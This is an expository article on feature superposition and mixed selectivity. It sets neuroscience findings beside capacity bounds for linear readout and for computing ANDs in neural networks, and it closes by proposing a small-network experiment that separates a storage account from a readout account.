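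The storage account is about overlap between feature directions in the activations, whereas the readout account requires overlap in the weights that lead into a nonlinearity. A researcher who measures only one could easily miss the other. In the three-neuron example, feature a enters the layer with weights (1, 0, 1) and feature b with weights (0, 1, 1), so the incoming weights overlap. But if we describe the resulting activations in terms of a, b and ab, the three feature directions are perpendicular.

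### Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

According to Tye and colleagues, the idea that a layer of mixed neurons makes a simple readout more powerful goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network whose middle layer had random connections to its inputs. Neuroscientists have since found evidence that animals might depend on such mixing.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings of more than 200 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. After a delay, its task was either to judge whether a new sequence matched the one it had seen or to look at the remembered objects in the order they had appeared. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to irregular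 mixtures of the task, the first object and the second object.

To measure dimensionality, Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) two-way splits of the 24 conditions a linear classifier could make from the neurons' noisy responses. If each neuron only added up separate responses to the task and the two objects, the population would place the conditions in a space of at most seven dimensions (one for the task and three for each object). By Cover's formula, a linear readout could then make at most 781,312 splits, less than 5% of the total. The recorded population came close to the maximum dimensionality that 24 conditions allow, which requires neurons to combine the task and objects nonlinearly in diverse ways.

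On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, although the identity of the objects could still be decoded. The readout account predicts this, because the brain would have the information but not in a form that a simple readout could combine. However, a general increase in noise on error trials would also damage the difficult splits first and leave the easy ones, such as the identity of one object, mostly intact. The correlation makes it likely that nonlinear mixing matters for behaviour but doesn't establish that its loss caused the mistakes.

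Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, later trained mice on a task that requires XOR. Each mouse ran through a virtual maze that began with either black or white walls. After a delay, it reached a junction with a black wall on one side and a white wall on the other, and was rewarded for turning towards the colour it had seen earlier. The correct turn is the XOR of the remembered colour and the layout of the junction, so neither determines it alone. After two to four months of training, 17 mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

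Kira and colleagues found neurons in mice that encoded a mixture of the remembered colour and the current view. These neurons emerged as the mice learned the task, which fits the expectation that changing the task should change the mixing. As a population, they predicted the mouse's choice efficiently before correct turns but not before incorrect ones. Kira and colleagues also switched off parts of the cortex with light and found that accurate decisions required visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas. But this silenced whole patches of tissue, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the mixed neurons within them.

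Dimensionality has one clear advantage over classifying neurons one at a time, which is that it doesn't change with the choice of variables. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It has mixed selectivity for those two variables, but someone who thinks in terms of the value of an action might call it pure. The dimensionality of the population depends only on where the points lie and on how the experimenter groups trials into conditions. Measuring it avoids part of the earlier problem that a researcher can always add ab to the list of features, but doesn't explain why the dimensionality is high.

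### What mixing costs

The most thorough way to mix two bits, a and b, is to have four neurons that each respond to exactly one of the four combinations of their values. A linear readout can then compute any function of a and b. But if the readout learns to report a only from examples in which b is 0, it learns how to use the neurons for (0, 0) and (1, 0) and nothing about the other two, which stay silent. When b changes to 1, only one of those two neurons responds, so the readout can't reliably report a. If one neuron represented a and another represented b, a readout trained on the same examples would still work.

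Kaufman and colleagues describe this test, in which a decoder trained under some conditions is applied under others, as cross-condition generalization. Representations based on linear mixing do well on it because the direction that encodes one variable stays the same when the others change. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* models the two ends of the trade-off. One model uses random nonlinear mixing, which separates conditions well but generalizes poorly. The other has minimal selectivity, limited to what the task needs, so it generalizes well but separates conditions poorly.

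A population can fall between these extremes. Suppose three neurons have responses a, b and εab, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. A decoder learns to report a from cases with b = 1, using the direction between the two average responses and a cut-off halfway between them. The cut-off is (1 + ε²)/2, and the decoder's reading for the new case a = 1, b = 0 is 1. If ε = 1, the reading equals the cut-off, but if ε = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.52 and the decoder is right by a wide margin. XOR is linearly readable in both cases, as a + b minus 2/ε times the third neuron's response, but a small ε makes this readout sensitive to noise. If each neuron has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the XOR readout has variance (2 + 4/ε²)σ², which is 6σ² for ε = 1 and 102σ² for ε = 0.2.

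Geometries of this intermediate sort seem to exist in the brain. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues reported that monkeys' neurons represented variables such as the current context in an "abstract" format, meaning that a decoder could generalize to conditions it hadn't seen, while the overall dimensionality remained high. To find the single neurons behind such generalization, *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* tested whether a linear model explained each neuron's firing better with an interaction term. It links generalization to the neurons with linear mixed selectivity. This is a reason for a network not to mix all its variables nonlinearly when some of them need to transfer to new situations.

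Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied a related form of generalization, responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. Their neurons mix several sources of information through random connections. When the neurons have a high threshold, each responds to few inputs. Similar inputs then produce clearly different patterns of activity, but so do noisy versions of the same input. A lower threshold makes the responses more stable but less distinct. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best compromise had each neuron responding to about a tenth of the inputs.

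The fly's sense of smell shows why some overlap between activity patterns is useful. According to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly's centre for learning about odours, a code with a single active cell per odour could represent only about 2,000 odours, one for each cell. The fly would also miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond. Overlap between the patterns for similar odours helps the fly treat them alike. This is generalization, which is neither storage nor the readout of nonlinear functions, so overlap is not automatically evidence for either account.

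Some forms of mixing make individual variables harder to decode without making any nonlinear function easier to read. Orhan and Ma studied this effect in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, where the variables are several objects in view at once and each neuron's response to the whole scene is a linear or nonlinear combination of its responses to the individual objects. Some combinations commonly observed in the cortex severely reduce how well the separate objects can be decoded, usually by more than even a large reduction in the neurons' gain (how strongly they respond) would.

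For example, two neurons might receive the values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of two objects and respond with $0.6s_1+0.4s_2$ and $0.4s_1+0.6s_2$, plus independent noise of variance σ². Recovering $s_1$ requires taking three times the first response minus twice the second, which gives an error variance of (9 + 4)σ² = 13σ². If each object had its own neuron, the error variance would be σ², and halving the gain of those neurons would raise it only to 4σ². Mixing increases the error this much because it makes the two objects' directions nearly parallel, and with equal weights of 0.5 the objects can't be separated at all. The 45-degree rotation of "French" and "dog" doesn't increase the error, because it keeps their directions perpendicular.

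### Mixing as protection against noise

Nonlinear mixing may also have a benefit unrelated to XOR. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, asked how often noise makes an ideal decoder mistake one stimulus for another. Their stimuli have K features with n possible values each. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values, and the code has a neuron for every such combination. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and order K gives every stimulus its own neuron.

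The population then needs $\binom{K}{O}n^O$ neurons, of which $\binom{K}{O}$ are active for any stimulus. Two stimuli that differ in one feature produce responses separated by a squared distance of $2\binom{K-1}{O-1}$. Dividing this by the number of active neurons, which serves as the energy cost, gives

$$\frac{2\binom{K-1}{O-1}}{\binom{K}{O}}=\frac{2O}{K}.$$

For the same energy, more mixing puts the responses further apart. When the signal is strong compared with the noise, the probability of an error is roughly the number of nearest neighbours times $Q\!\left(\mathrm{SNR}\sqrt{O/2K}\right)$, where Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. With three features, five values each and an SNR of 9, the formulas give:

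| Order | Neurons | Squared distance per unit of energy | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.33 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 (full mixing) | 125 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

The advantage requires many more neurons. When Johnston and colleagues included the energy needed to maintain them, a mixed code still outperformed a pure one once the total energy reached n²K² in their units. Pure codes can perform better if the size of an error matters more than its frequency. A fully mixed code, in its basic form, is as likely to confuse an angle of 90° with 180° as with 100°, and at low energy these large errors outweigh its lower error rate. Noise in the inputs before mixing can also favour less mixed codes. Kaufman and colleagues similarly say that nonlinear mixing can be more or less robust to noise, depending on the circumstances.

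This offers an explanation of nonlinear mixing other than the readout account. Johnston and colleagues looked at recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, part of the monkey parietal cortex, where neurons encoded two features that were independent in the task. The neurons mixed them nonlinearly even though no useful behaviour required a linear readout of the combination. So finding nonlinear mixing doesn't show that a later circuit reads nonlinear functions from it. To show that, one has to find the function the circuit needs and check that the mixing supports it.

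### From the cortex to artificial networks

Tye and colleagues now regard mixed selectivity as ubiquitous across species and brain functions, but they don't think the brain mixes everything. Reaching the maximum dimensionality takes a number of neurons comparable to the number of cases, which is 2ⱽ for V binary variables. For 20 variables, that is about a million. If the variables fall into two groups of ten that never need mixing with each other, the number drops to 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048. Tye and colleagues suggest that the brain uses its rhythms and chemical signals to select which variables to mix at a given moment.

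The algebra carries over to artificial networks unchanged, as does the mechanism by which a ReLU neuron turns a weighted sum into a derived feature, but the expectation of very high dimensionality carries over less well. As Tye and colleagues explain, a high-dimensional code is most useful to a population that has no information about which task it will have to support, perhaps because its neurons don't receive detailed error signals. Artificial networks do receive such signals through backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change during training, so a network trained on one task can learn only the few nonlinear mixtures the task requires. If the readout account is right about such a network, we should expect selective mixing, and low dimensionality wouldn't refute the account.

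The reliability argument also changes for artificial networks, because their neurons usually don't fire noisily or use energy for each spike. Interference between features can still act somewhat like noise.

The largest difference is in the variables. Neuroscientists typically study a handful of task variables, each of which takes every value often, and they can record from the animal in all the combinations. The features in Shi and colleagues' survey are mostly sparse. A layer with 10,000 such features has about 50 million pairs, so no experimenter can test them all and no layer of ordinary width can give each pair its own neuron. Sparsity helps the network here, since few pairs are active on any input, and some constructions exploit this to compute many ANDs at once. (Sparse features aren't the same as sparse neurons. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*,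 note that sparse activity and high dimensionality can coexist, but there the sparsity belongs to the neurons' responses.)

Sparsity also changes what a successful readout proves. Let a and b be independent, each on with probability p, and let a linear readout have access to a and b alone, with no nonlinear mixing. The share of variance it can explain is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{XOR}}=1-\frac{2p(1-p)}{1-2p(1-p)},\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{AND}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

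| p | R² for XOR | R² for AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

When two bits are balanced, as in a typical neuroscience task, a linear readout explains none of the variance in their XOR without nonlinear mixing, so XOR is an excellent test for such mixing. Rare features are almost never on together, so a + b closely approximates their XOR. A probe that accurately reads the XOR of two rare features from a language model is therefore weak evidence of nonlinear mixing, unless the experimenter balances the four cases. For AND, by contrast, a weighted sum explains less as the features become rarer.

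## What a crowded layer can store, expose to a linear readout, and compute

A layer can store features that no linear readout recovers, and it can make derived features linearly readable even if the rest of the network never uses them. Theorists have worked out how wide a layer must be for storage, for linear readout and for computation, and the three widths differ a lot. The results below concern d features in a layer of width m, with at most k features active at once. Most give only the order of growth, without constant factors.

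### Storing features for a sparse decoder

Counting gives a rough estimate of the width needed for storage. There are at least (d/k)ᵏ ways to choose which k of the d features are active, so specifying the active set takes about k log₂(d/k) bits. If each neuron carries a fixed number of usable bits, the layer needs a width of order k log(d/k).

A width of this order is also enough. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, start from a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from few measurements. For a suitable W of this width, a decoder can recover every list f with at most k nonzero entries exactly from h = Wf. The decoder, basis pursuit, considers all the lists that would produce the same activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

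$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f'}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|f'_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad Wf'=h .$$

The penalty in a sparse autoencoder serves a similar purpose, but basis pursuit has an easier job because it knows W in advance.

In the earlier example of a million features, increasing the number of active ones from 100 to 200 nearly doubles k log(d/k), from about 920 to about 1,700.

A neuron in the next layer can't run basis pursuit, which solves a new optimization problem for every input. Several layers together might do something similar. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general kind. So a feature that one linear readout misses may still be available to the network.

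### Recovering every feature with a linear readout

Linear readouts suffer from interference, and the Welch bound of 1974 limits how small it can be. Suppose all feature directions have length one. The Gram matrix then has d ones on its diagonal and at most m nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to d, so their squares sum to at least d²/m, which is also a lower limit on the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

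$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)} .$$

At least one pair must overlap by at least the square root of this amount. The pentagon meets the limit exactly. The formula gives 3/8, or 0.375, which is also the average of the squares of the pentagon's inner products, 0.31 and −0.81. When d is much larger than m, the limit is close to 1/m, so a typical overlap is at least about 1/√m.

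Each active feature adds interference of roughly 1/√m. In the worst case, the contributions from all k active features have the same sign and add up to k/√m. Keeping that sum below a tolerance ε requires m to be at least k²/ε².

Garg and colleagues made this rough argument precise. They ask for one fixed readout $v_i$ per feature such that

$$|v_i\cdot h-f_i|<\varepsilon$$

for every feature i and every list f with at most k nonzero values between −1 and 1. For a fixed tolerance, a width of order k² log d is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. With a million features, going from 10 active features to 20 multiplies the sufficient width by 4 and the necessary one by about 2.9. The width for a sparse decoder grows by a factor of only 1.9.

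The proof that k² log d is enough uses a W with random entries of ±1/√m and sets $v_i=w_i$. The probability that a given pair of directions overlaps by more than μ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so if m exceeds 4 ln(d)/μ², some choice of entries keeps every overlap to at most μ. Up to k active features then cause a total error of at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k limits this error to ε, and any width above 4k² ln(d)/ε² is then enough. The k² arises because μ shrinks as 1/k and the width bound grows as 1/μ².

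The lower bound is harder, because a readout may point in a different direction from its feature. Garg and colleagues therefore study the matrix of inner products $v_i\cdot w_j$ between readouts and features, which has rank at most m. Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal can't be close to zero everywhere else. So if m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's readout by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some readout to have 2k features that each disturb it by this much. At least k of them do so with the same sign, and an input that activates exactly k of those shifts the readout by more than ε.

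Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely changes the result. The lower bound also holds for the easier task of deciding whether each binary feature is on or off. The earlier example of two features in one dimension doesn't contradict this bound, because its ReLU decoder sometimes fails and the theorem covers only decoders that never fail.

### How much the worst case matters

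A probe tested on ordinary inputs will rarely encounter the worst case. If the feature directions are random and unrelated to which features are active, positive and negative interference partly cancel. The sum of k interference terms then has a typical size of √(k/m) instead of the worst-case k/√m, so the width m needs to grow only in proportion to k.

Vompa proves a precise version. For any fixed set of k active features, with random directions and no noise, a linear readout keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

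$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

The table applies the formulas to a million features, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Requirement | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoder, every active set (constant factor omitted) | k ln(d/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Linear readout, a given active set with 99% probability | (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) | 1,529 | 3,058 |
| Linear readout, every active set | 4k² ln(d)/ε² | 22,105 | 88,419 |

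The last two rows give sufficient widths, and a better arrangement might need less width. The two results are compatible because one set of directions can work for almost all active sets and still fail on a few. Vompa also simulated random directions, with 2 to 24 active features and widths from 64 to 512, and found that an approximation based on the normal distribution predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

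Directions in trained networks may be related to the inputs. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, so their interference helps in ordinary text. But in "Christmas in July", a readout for "December" could pick up a false signal. A probe that does well on ordinary text can therefore fail on unusual combinations, and an experimenter has to test such combinations deliberately to detect the failure.

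Even strongly overlapping feature directions can allow an accurate linear readout. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_i$ and two further vectors, p and q, which are nearly perpendicular to the $c_i$ and to each other. They then set

$$w_i=c_i+\lambda p,\qquad v_i=c_i+\lambda q .$$

With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readouts, while a feature and its own readout have a cosine of only about 0.1. Each readout still recovers its own feature with little interference, because the product $v_i\cdot w_j$ stays close to $c_i\cdot c_j$. This requires long vectors. If both the directions and the readouts must have lengths near one, an accurate readout has to point in almost the same direction as its feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

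### All pairwise ANDs from shared neurons

The discussion so far covers reading back input features, but the readout account is about features computed from them, such as ANDs. With 1,000 features, giving each pair its own AND neuron, as in the earlier XOR example, would take 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more efficient method, called universal AND. The weight from each feature to each neuron is 1 with some small probability p, and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of the features connected to it are active. A linear readout recovers the AND of a and b by averaging the neurons connected to both.

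Suppose there are 1,000 features, 5 of them active, and 10,000 neurons with p = 0.05. A neuron then receives about 50 features, and a given pair has about 25 neurons in common. If both a and b are on, each of those 25 neurons outputs 1 plus the number of other active features it receives. If only a is on, its input of 1 cancels the bias, and the neuron outputs just the number of other active features it receives. If both are off, the neuron responds only when it receives at least two of the other active features. The average readings are:

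| a and b | Other active features | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3 | 1.15 |
| One on | 4 | 0.20 |
| Both off | 5 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the cases on average, with one neuron for every 50 ANDs. Individual pairs vary because some have fewer neurons in common or share them with an unlucky combination of features. In a wider layer, p can be smaller while each pair still has enough neurons in common, so the interference falls roughly as 1/√m. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required width grows only as a power of log d.

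That result assumes that every input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron receives its features with interference, and the layer needs more neurons. The theorem for this case gives a width of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract gives a more conservative d^(2/3), which is also the rate for the deep networks described below.

Universal AND combines both accounts. Each neuron mixes about 50 features before a nonlinearity, as the readout account requires, and the layer holds many more derived features than it has neurons, as in superposition.

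### Random layers do it too

Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND of features linearly readable with small error, if the layer is wide enough and few features are active at once. The layer doesn't need a bias because the random weights make some of the ReLU's inputs negative.

The readout compares two groups of neurons. In one group the weights from a and b have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. When only a is on, the average output is the same in both groups, about 0.40 if the weights have variance one. When both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and those with opposite signs partly cancel, so the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33. Subtracting one group's average from the other's and dividing by 0.47 gives approximately a AND b. (Other active features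 blur the difference, and a wider layer averages the blur away.)

A common kind of evidence for the readout account is a probe that recovers the AND of two features from a trained layer. This evidence is weak unless the probe does better than one on a random layer of the same shape. Hänni and colleagues likewise warn interpretability researchers that a probe may detect concepts the network never uses.

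### Why later layers need small errors

Researchers often count a binary feature as linearly represented if some threshold on a weighted sum separates the inputs where it is on from those where it is off. A network needs more than this separation to combine two features in a later step.

Let x and y be the readings for features a and b, where a positive reading means the feature is on. Suppose three inputs give the readings (1, −0.01), (−0.01, 1) and (−1, −1), so none of them has both features on. A fourth input, with readings (0.01, 0.01), has both on. The midpoint of the first two inputs is (0.495, 0.495), and the fourth input lies on the segment between that midpoint and (−1, −1). Any line that has the first three inputs on one side must therefore have the fourth on that side too. So a AND b is not linearly separable, even though a and b each are.

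Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of two separable features can remain inseparable even after another layer of ReLU neurons. A neuron with large weights could widen the gap between −0.01 and 0.01, but separability allows arbitrarily small gaps.

They therefore require the readout to return a value within ε of 0 when a feature is off and within ε of 1 when it is on. Features that meet this stricter standard do compose. If x and y are the readings for two features, ReLU(x + y − 1) is within 2ε of the AND of those features. With ε = 0.1, it returns at least 0.8 when both features are on and at most 0.2 otherwise.

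The error doubles in this step, though. After two more steps it could reach 0.8, and the readings would no longer mean anything. Hänni and colleagues solve the problem by inserting error-correction layers between the computing layers. For a single reading x, two neurons can do the correction:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.5).$$

A pair of neurons can clean up a noisy reading by returning exactly 0 for readings below 0.25 and exactly 1 for readings above 0.75. Giving every feature its own pair would take too many neurons, so the network cleans the readings in superposition instead. A layer of width m can reduce the interference among about m^1.5 features at once. By alternating these layers with layers that compute the logic, a network of width about d^(2/3)k² can imitate a logical circuit with d signals per step, for any number of steps up to a power of d. It does so for all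 but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most k signals are on at every step.

### Computing a chosen set of derived features

With universal AND, a reader can choose which derived features to read from the layer. A network that must pass a particular set of them to its next layer faces a stricter limit. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing an arbitrary set of d′ derived features takes at least order √(d′ log d′) neurons, whereas representing them can take as few as order log d′ dimensions when few are active.

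The lower bound comes from counting possible tasks. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of 10,000 different ANDs of 1,000 input features, given the right parameters. The first AND can be any of 499,500 pairs, the second any of the remaining 499,499, and so on. Each list needs different parameter values, so the parameters must hold at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists, about 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the network needs at least 23,600 parameters. If they all belong to one square matrix, the layer has at least 154 neurons. Representing the 10,000 results, by contrast, takes a width of order ln 10,000, which is about 9 before constant factors.

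In general, the parameters must hold on the order of d′ log d′ bits. The square root arises because a square matrix for m neurons has m² entries. m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m derived features chosen in this way.

Universal AND makes about d²/2 ANDs readable with far fewer than d neurons, but it doesn't break this limit. It always computes the same function, so its neurons needn't record which ANDs are wanted. The readout weights specify that choice, and they differ for every pair and don't count towards the network's width. A network that must output 10,000 particular ANDs in a particular order has to store the choice in its own parameters.

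The lower bound depends on several assumptions:

- The architecture must be able to compute every task in the family. A single task may have a pattern that makes it much cheaper.
- Each parameter holds a constant number of bits, and the weight matrices are square, with a limited number of layers. Without these assumptions the bound applies to the total number of bits and not directly to the width.
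- The order of the outputs matters. If only the set of outputs matters, Adler and Shavit have a weaker bound.

It doesn't depend on the activation function, though, and it survives if the network gets some fraction of the inputs wrong.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound, with order √d′ log d′ neurons and a constant number of layers. For most ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each required output and send both of its inputs to that set. A bias of −1 removes the signal unless both inputs are on, and later steps average over the set and clean up the noise. In universal AND, by contrast, each input has its own random set of neurons, and a pair uses the neurons its two sets share. Assigning neurons to outputs causes less interference when each input takes part in few outputs, but inputs that take part in many outputs need neurons assigned to them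 instead. The networks make no errors, but the basic construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by order k2ᵏ log d, which quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

### What the geometry can't reveal

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions come as close to the Welch limit as the feature directions in a trained layer do. We therefore can't infer from closeness to the limit which purpose the feature directions suit, or that training has arranged them efficiently, though some researchers have taken it as a sign of efficient arrangement.

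Their measure uses the leverage of each feature,

$$\ell_i=w_i^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}w_i .$$

Consider all linear readouts that return exactly 1 when feature i alone is active with value 1. For each of them, add up the squared interference from the other features. The smallest total that any of these readouts achieves is $1/\ell_i-1$. Features with low leverage are therefore hard to read. The leverages always sum to m, and the best achievable interference, divided by the Welch limit, is

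$$R=\frac{m}{d(d-m)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac1{\ell_i}-d\right).$$

R equals 1 exactly when every feature has the same leverage, m/d, so the distance from the limit measures only how unevenly the features share the space. Random directions share it almost evenly, and in seven random sets R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

An even share can also be useless for storage. Borobia and colleagues give the example of several identical copies of a set of perpendicular directions. With four features in a plane, features 1 and 3 could both point right and features 2 and 4 could both point up. R is 1, but no decoder can tell feature 1 from feature 3. Reversing features 3 and 4 gives two antipodal pairs. R is still 1, because it ignores signs, yet a ReLU decoder can read all four features as long as the two features in a pair are never active together. This second layout is among the most common in the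 toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. R ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 and was always higher than for a matrix of random directions with the same shape. They compared one set of autoencoders with a set trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialized copy of the model, for which R was lower in all ten layers, between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The extra unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model learned rather than from fitting an autoencoder, although this rests on a single pair of models. Dead latents also affect R, because their directions are included in the calculation.

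None of this favours either account. Uneven leverage means that some features are harder to read than others, which could result from which features occur together or from what later layers compute. Near-even leverage doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because random weights produce it without training. With a ReLU, random weights also make pairwise ANDs readable.

### Differences an experimenter can measure

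The theory suggests several measurements for a layer whose features are known. One is to compare a sparse decoder with a linear readout as the number of active features increases. If the sparse decoder still works where the linear readout fails, the layer stores features that a single neuron can't read linearly. The test should include active sets chosen to cause the most interference, because random sets can hide the k² scaling.

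For derived features, the size of the readout error matters more than classification accuracy, and it should be compared with the error from an untrained layer of the same shape. The experimenter can also keep the inputs the same and change only how many derived features the network must output. The width needed to store the original features then stays constant. But if the network must be able to produce any chosen list of ANDs, Adler and Shavit's bound implies that quadrupling the length of the list at least roughly doubles the minimum width.

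The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to every network that meets its conditions, trained or not. The constructions are weaker evidence about trained networks, since they prove only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may find quite different weights, and which ones it finds can depend on details unrelated to capacity. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks on the same kind of task with two different losses. At width 200 with 400 features, a loss based on the fourth power of the error produced codes in which a linear threshold could detect even the worst feature with about eight features active, compared with about six for random directions. With the ordinary squared error, the worst feature became unreadable as soon as two features could be active, and R rose to about 30.

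## Designing an experiment that separates the two accounts

The storage and readout accounts give different reasons for the same overlap, so an experiment has to vary one reason while holding the other fixed. Small networks with ground-truth features allow this. A ground-truth feature is one whose value the experimenters know because they built the data from it. The procedure below is a synthesis of methods from several papers rather than one published protocol:

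1. Fix the features, how often each occurs, and how often they occur together.
2. Train networks that differ only in their target. One reproduces the features, another computes chosen pairwise functions of them, and another does both.
3. Measure the overlap between feature directions, how well different decoders recover each feature, and how well a linear readout recovers pairwise functions that the network did or didn't have to compute.
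4. Change the activations and check what happens to the output.

### Ten features with known statistics

A convenient small case has 10 binary features, with at most two active on any input. That leaves only 56 possible inputs (one with no active features, 10 with one and 45 with two), so the experimenter can show the network all of them equally often.

The data statistics have to stay fixed because they also shape the geometry. Elhage and colleagues found that, under the same training objective, features that tend to occur together take perpendicular directions, while features that rarely occur together take opposite ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that correlations in internet text produce clusters of related words, especially in networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so weight decay also has to be the same in every network.

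Even in the ten-feature data, any two features have a correlation of about −0.10, because at most two can be active at once and each active feature makes the others a little less likely. This correlation is the same for every pair, so it can't explain why a network treats one pair differently from another.

On these 56 inputs, a weighted sum of the ten features explains 74% of the variance in the XOR of any two of them and 19% of the variance in their AND. A readout of XOR or AND counts as evidence of nonlinear mixing only if it explains more of the variance than this weighted sum does.

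### Networks that differ only in their target

Each network passes the ten features through a hidden layer of m ReLU neurons with biases, and then to ReLU output neurons. The storing network must reproduce the features, the computing network must output the XOR of each of 20 chosen feature pairs, and the combined network must do both.

Choosing 20 of the 45 pairs leaves 25 unneeded ones for comparison. *Compressed Computation* (2025) instead trains a one-layer network on the AND of every pair, with a trainable readout that stands in for probes or later layers. That suits a study of capacity but leaves no unneeded pairs. If each feature belongs to four of the chosen pairs, no feature matters more than another. The experimenter can repeat the training with other sets of 20, so that the same pair is needed in some networks and unneeded in others.

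XOR is a better target than AND because an output neuron with a ReLU can compute a AND b by itself, as ReLU(a + b − 1), from a hidden layer that only stores a and b. It can't do this for XOR, by the same four inequalities as before, so the hidden layer has to combine a and b nonlinearly. The design has to keep the output ReLU because without it, sharing neurons has no advantage for storage. The hidden ReLUs still allow storage, because a neuron with a bias of 1 can hold two features with opposite signs as 1 + f₁ − f₂, which is never negative.

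In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the readout reuses the feature directions, so overlap always causes interference. Here the networks have different numbers of outputs, so they need separate readout weights. When there are at least as many neurons as features, such a readout can undo most overlap exactly, and training doesn't push the directions apart. Overlap in the storing network would then mean very little. The experimenter can make overlap harmful again by adding a little noise to the activations and capping their size in every network, because separating nearly parallel directions amplifies noise.

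*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison. It trained the toy architecture with 50 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions, and repeated each training run ten times. In one version the network had to reproduce its input. In others it had to judge which of three items lay nearest to a probe item on a circle or a line. Reproducing the input gave nearly perpendicular directions, while the circle task gave overlapping directions for neighbouring items. So the target can change the geometry, but this is a weak test of the readout account. The network's similarity score for two items is just the inner product of their directions, with negative values set to zero, so training on a similarity task almost directly specifies a particular pattern of overlap.

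*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) has nearly identical small networks compute absolute values or XORs. However, the absolute-value network had 6 inputs and the XOR network had 12, and their inputs were sampled differently, so a difference in geometry could come from the data. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) varies the targets more systematically. It places 8 or 32 clusters of inputs at random, and the number of binary targets ranges from one to one fewer than the number of clusters. The hidden geometry depended on both the targets and whether the neurons used a ReLU or the smooth function tanh, so the experiment should also hold the activation function fixed.

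### How many neurons the targets need

With 10 features and at most two active, exact linear readout of all 10 features and their 45 ANDs takes 55 neurons plus a constant. If a weighted sum of the constant, the features and the ANDs is zero on all 56 possible inputs, then every weight must be zero. This follows for the constant from the input with no active features, then for each feature from the inputs with one, and then for each AND from the inputs with two. The constant, features and ANDs are therefore 56 linearly independent functions. Linear readouts of m neurons and a constant can produce at most m + 1 such functions, so m must be at least 55. Using one neuron for each feature and each AND, 55 are enough.

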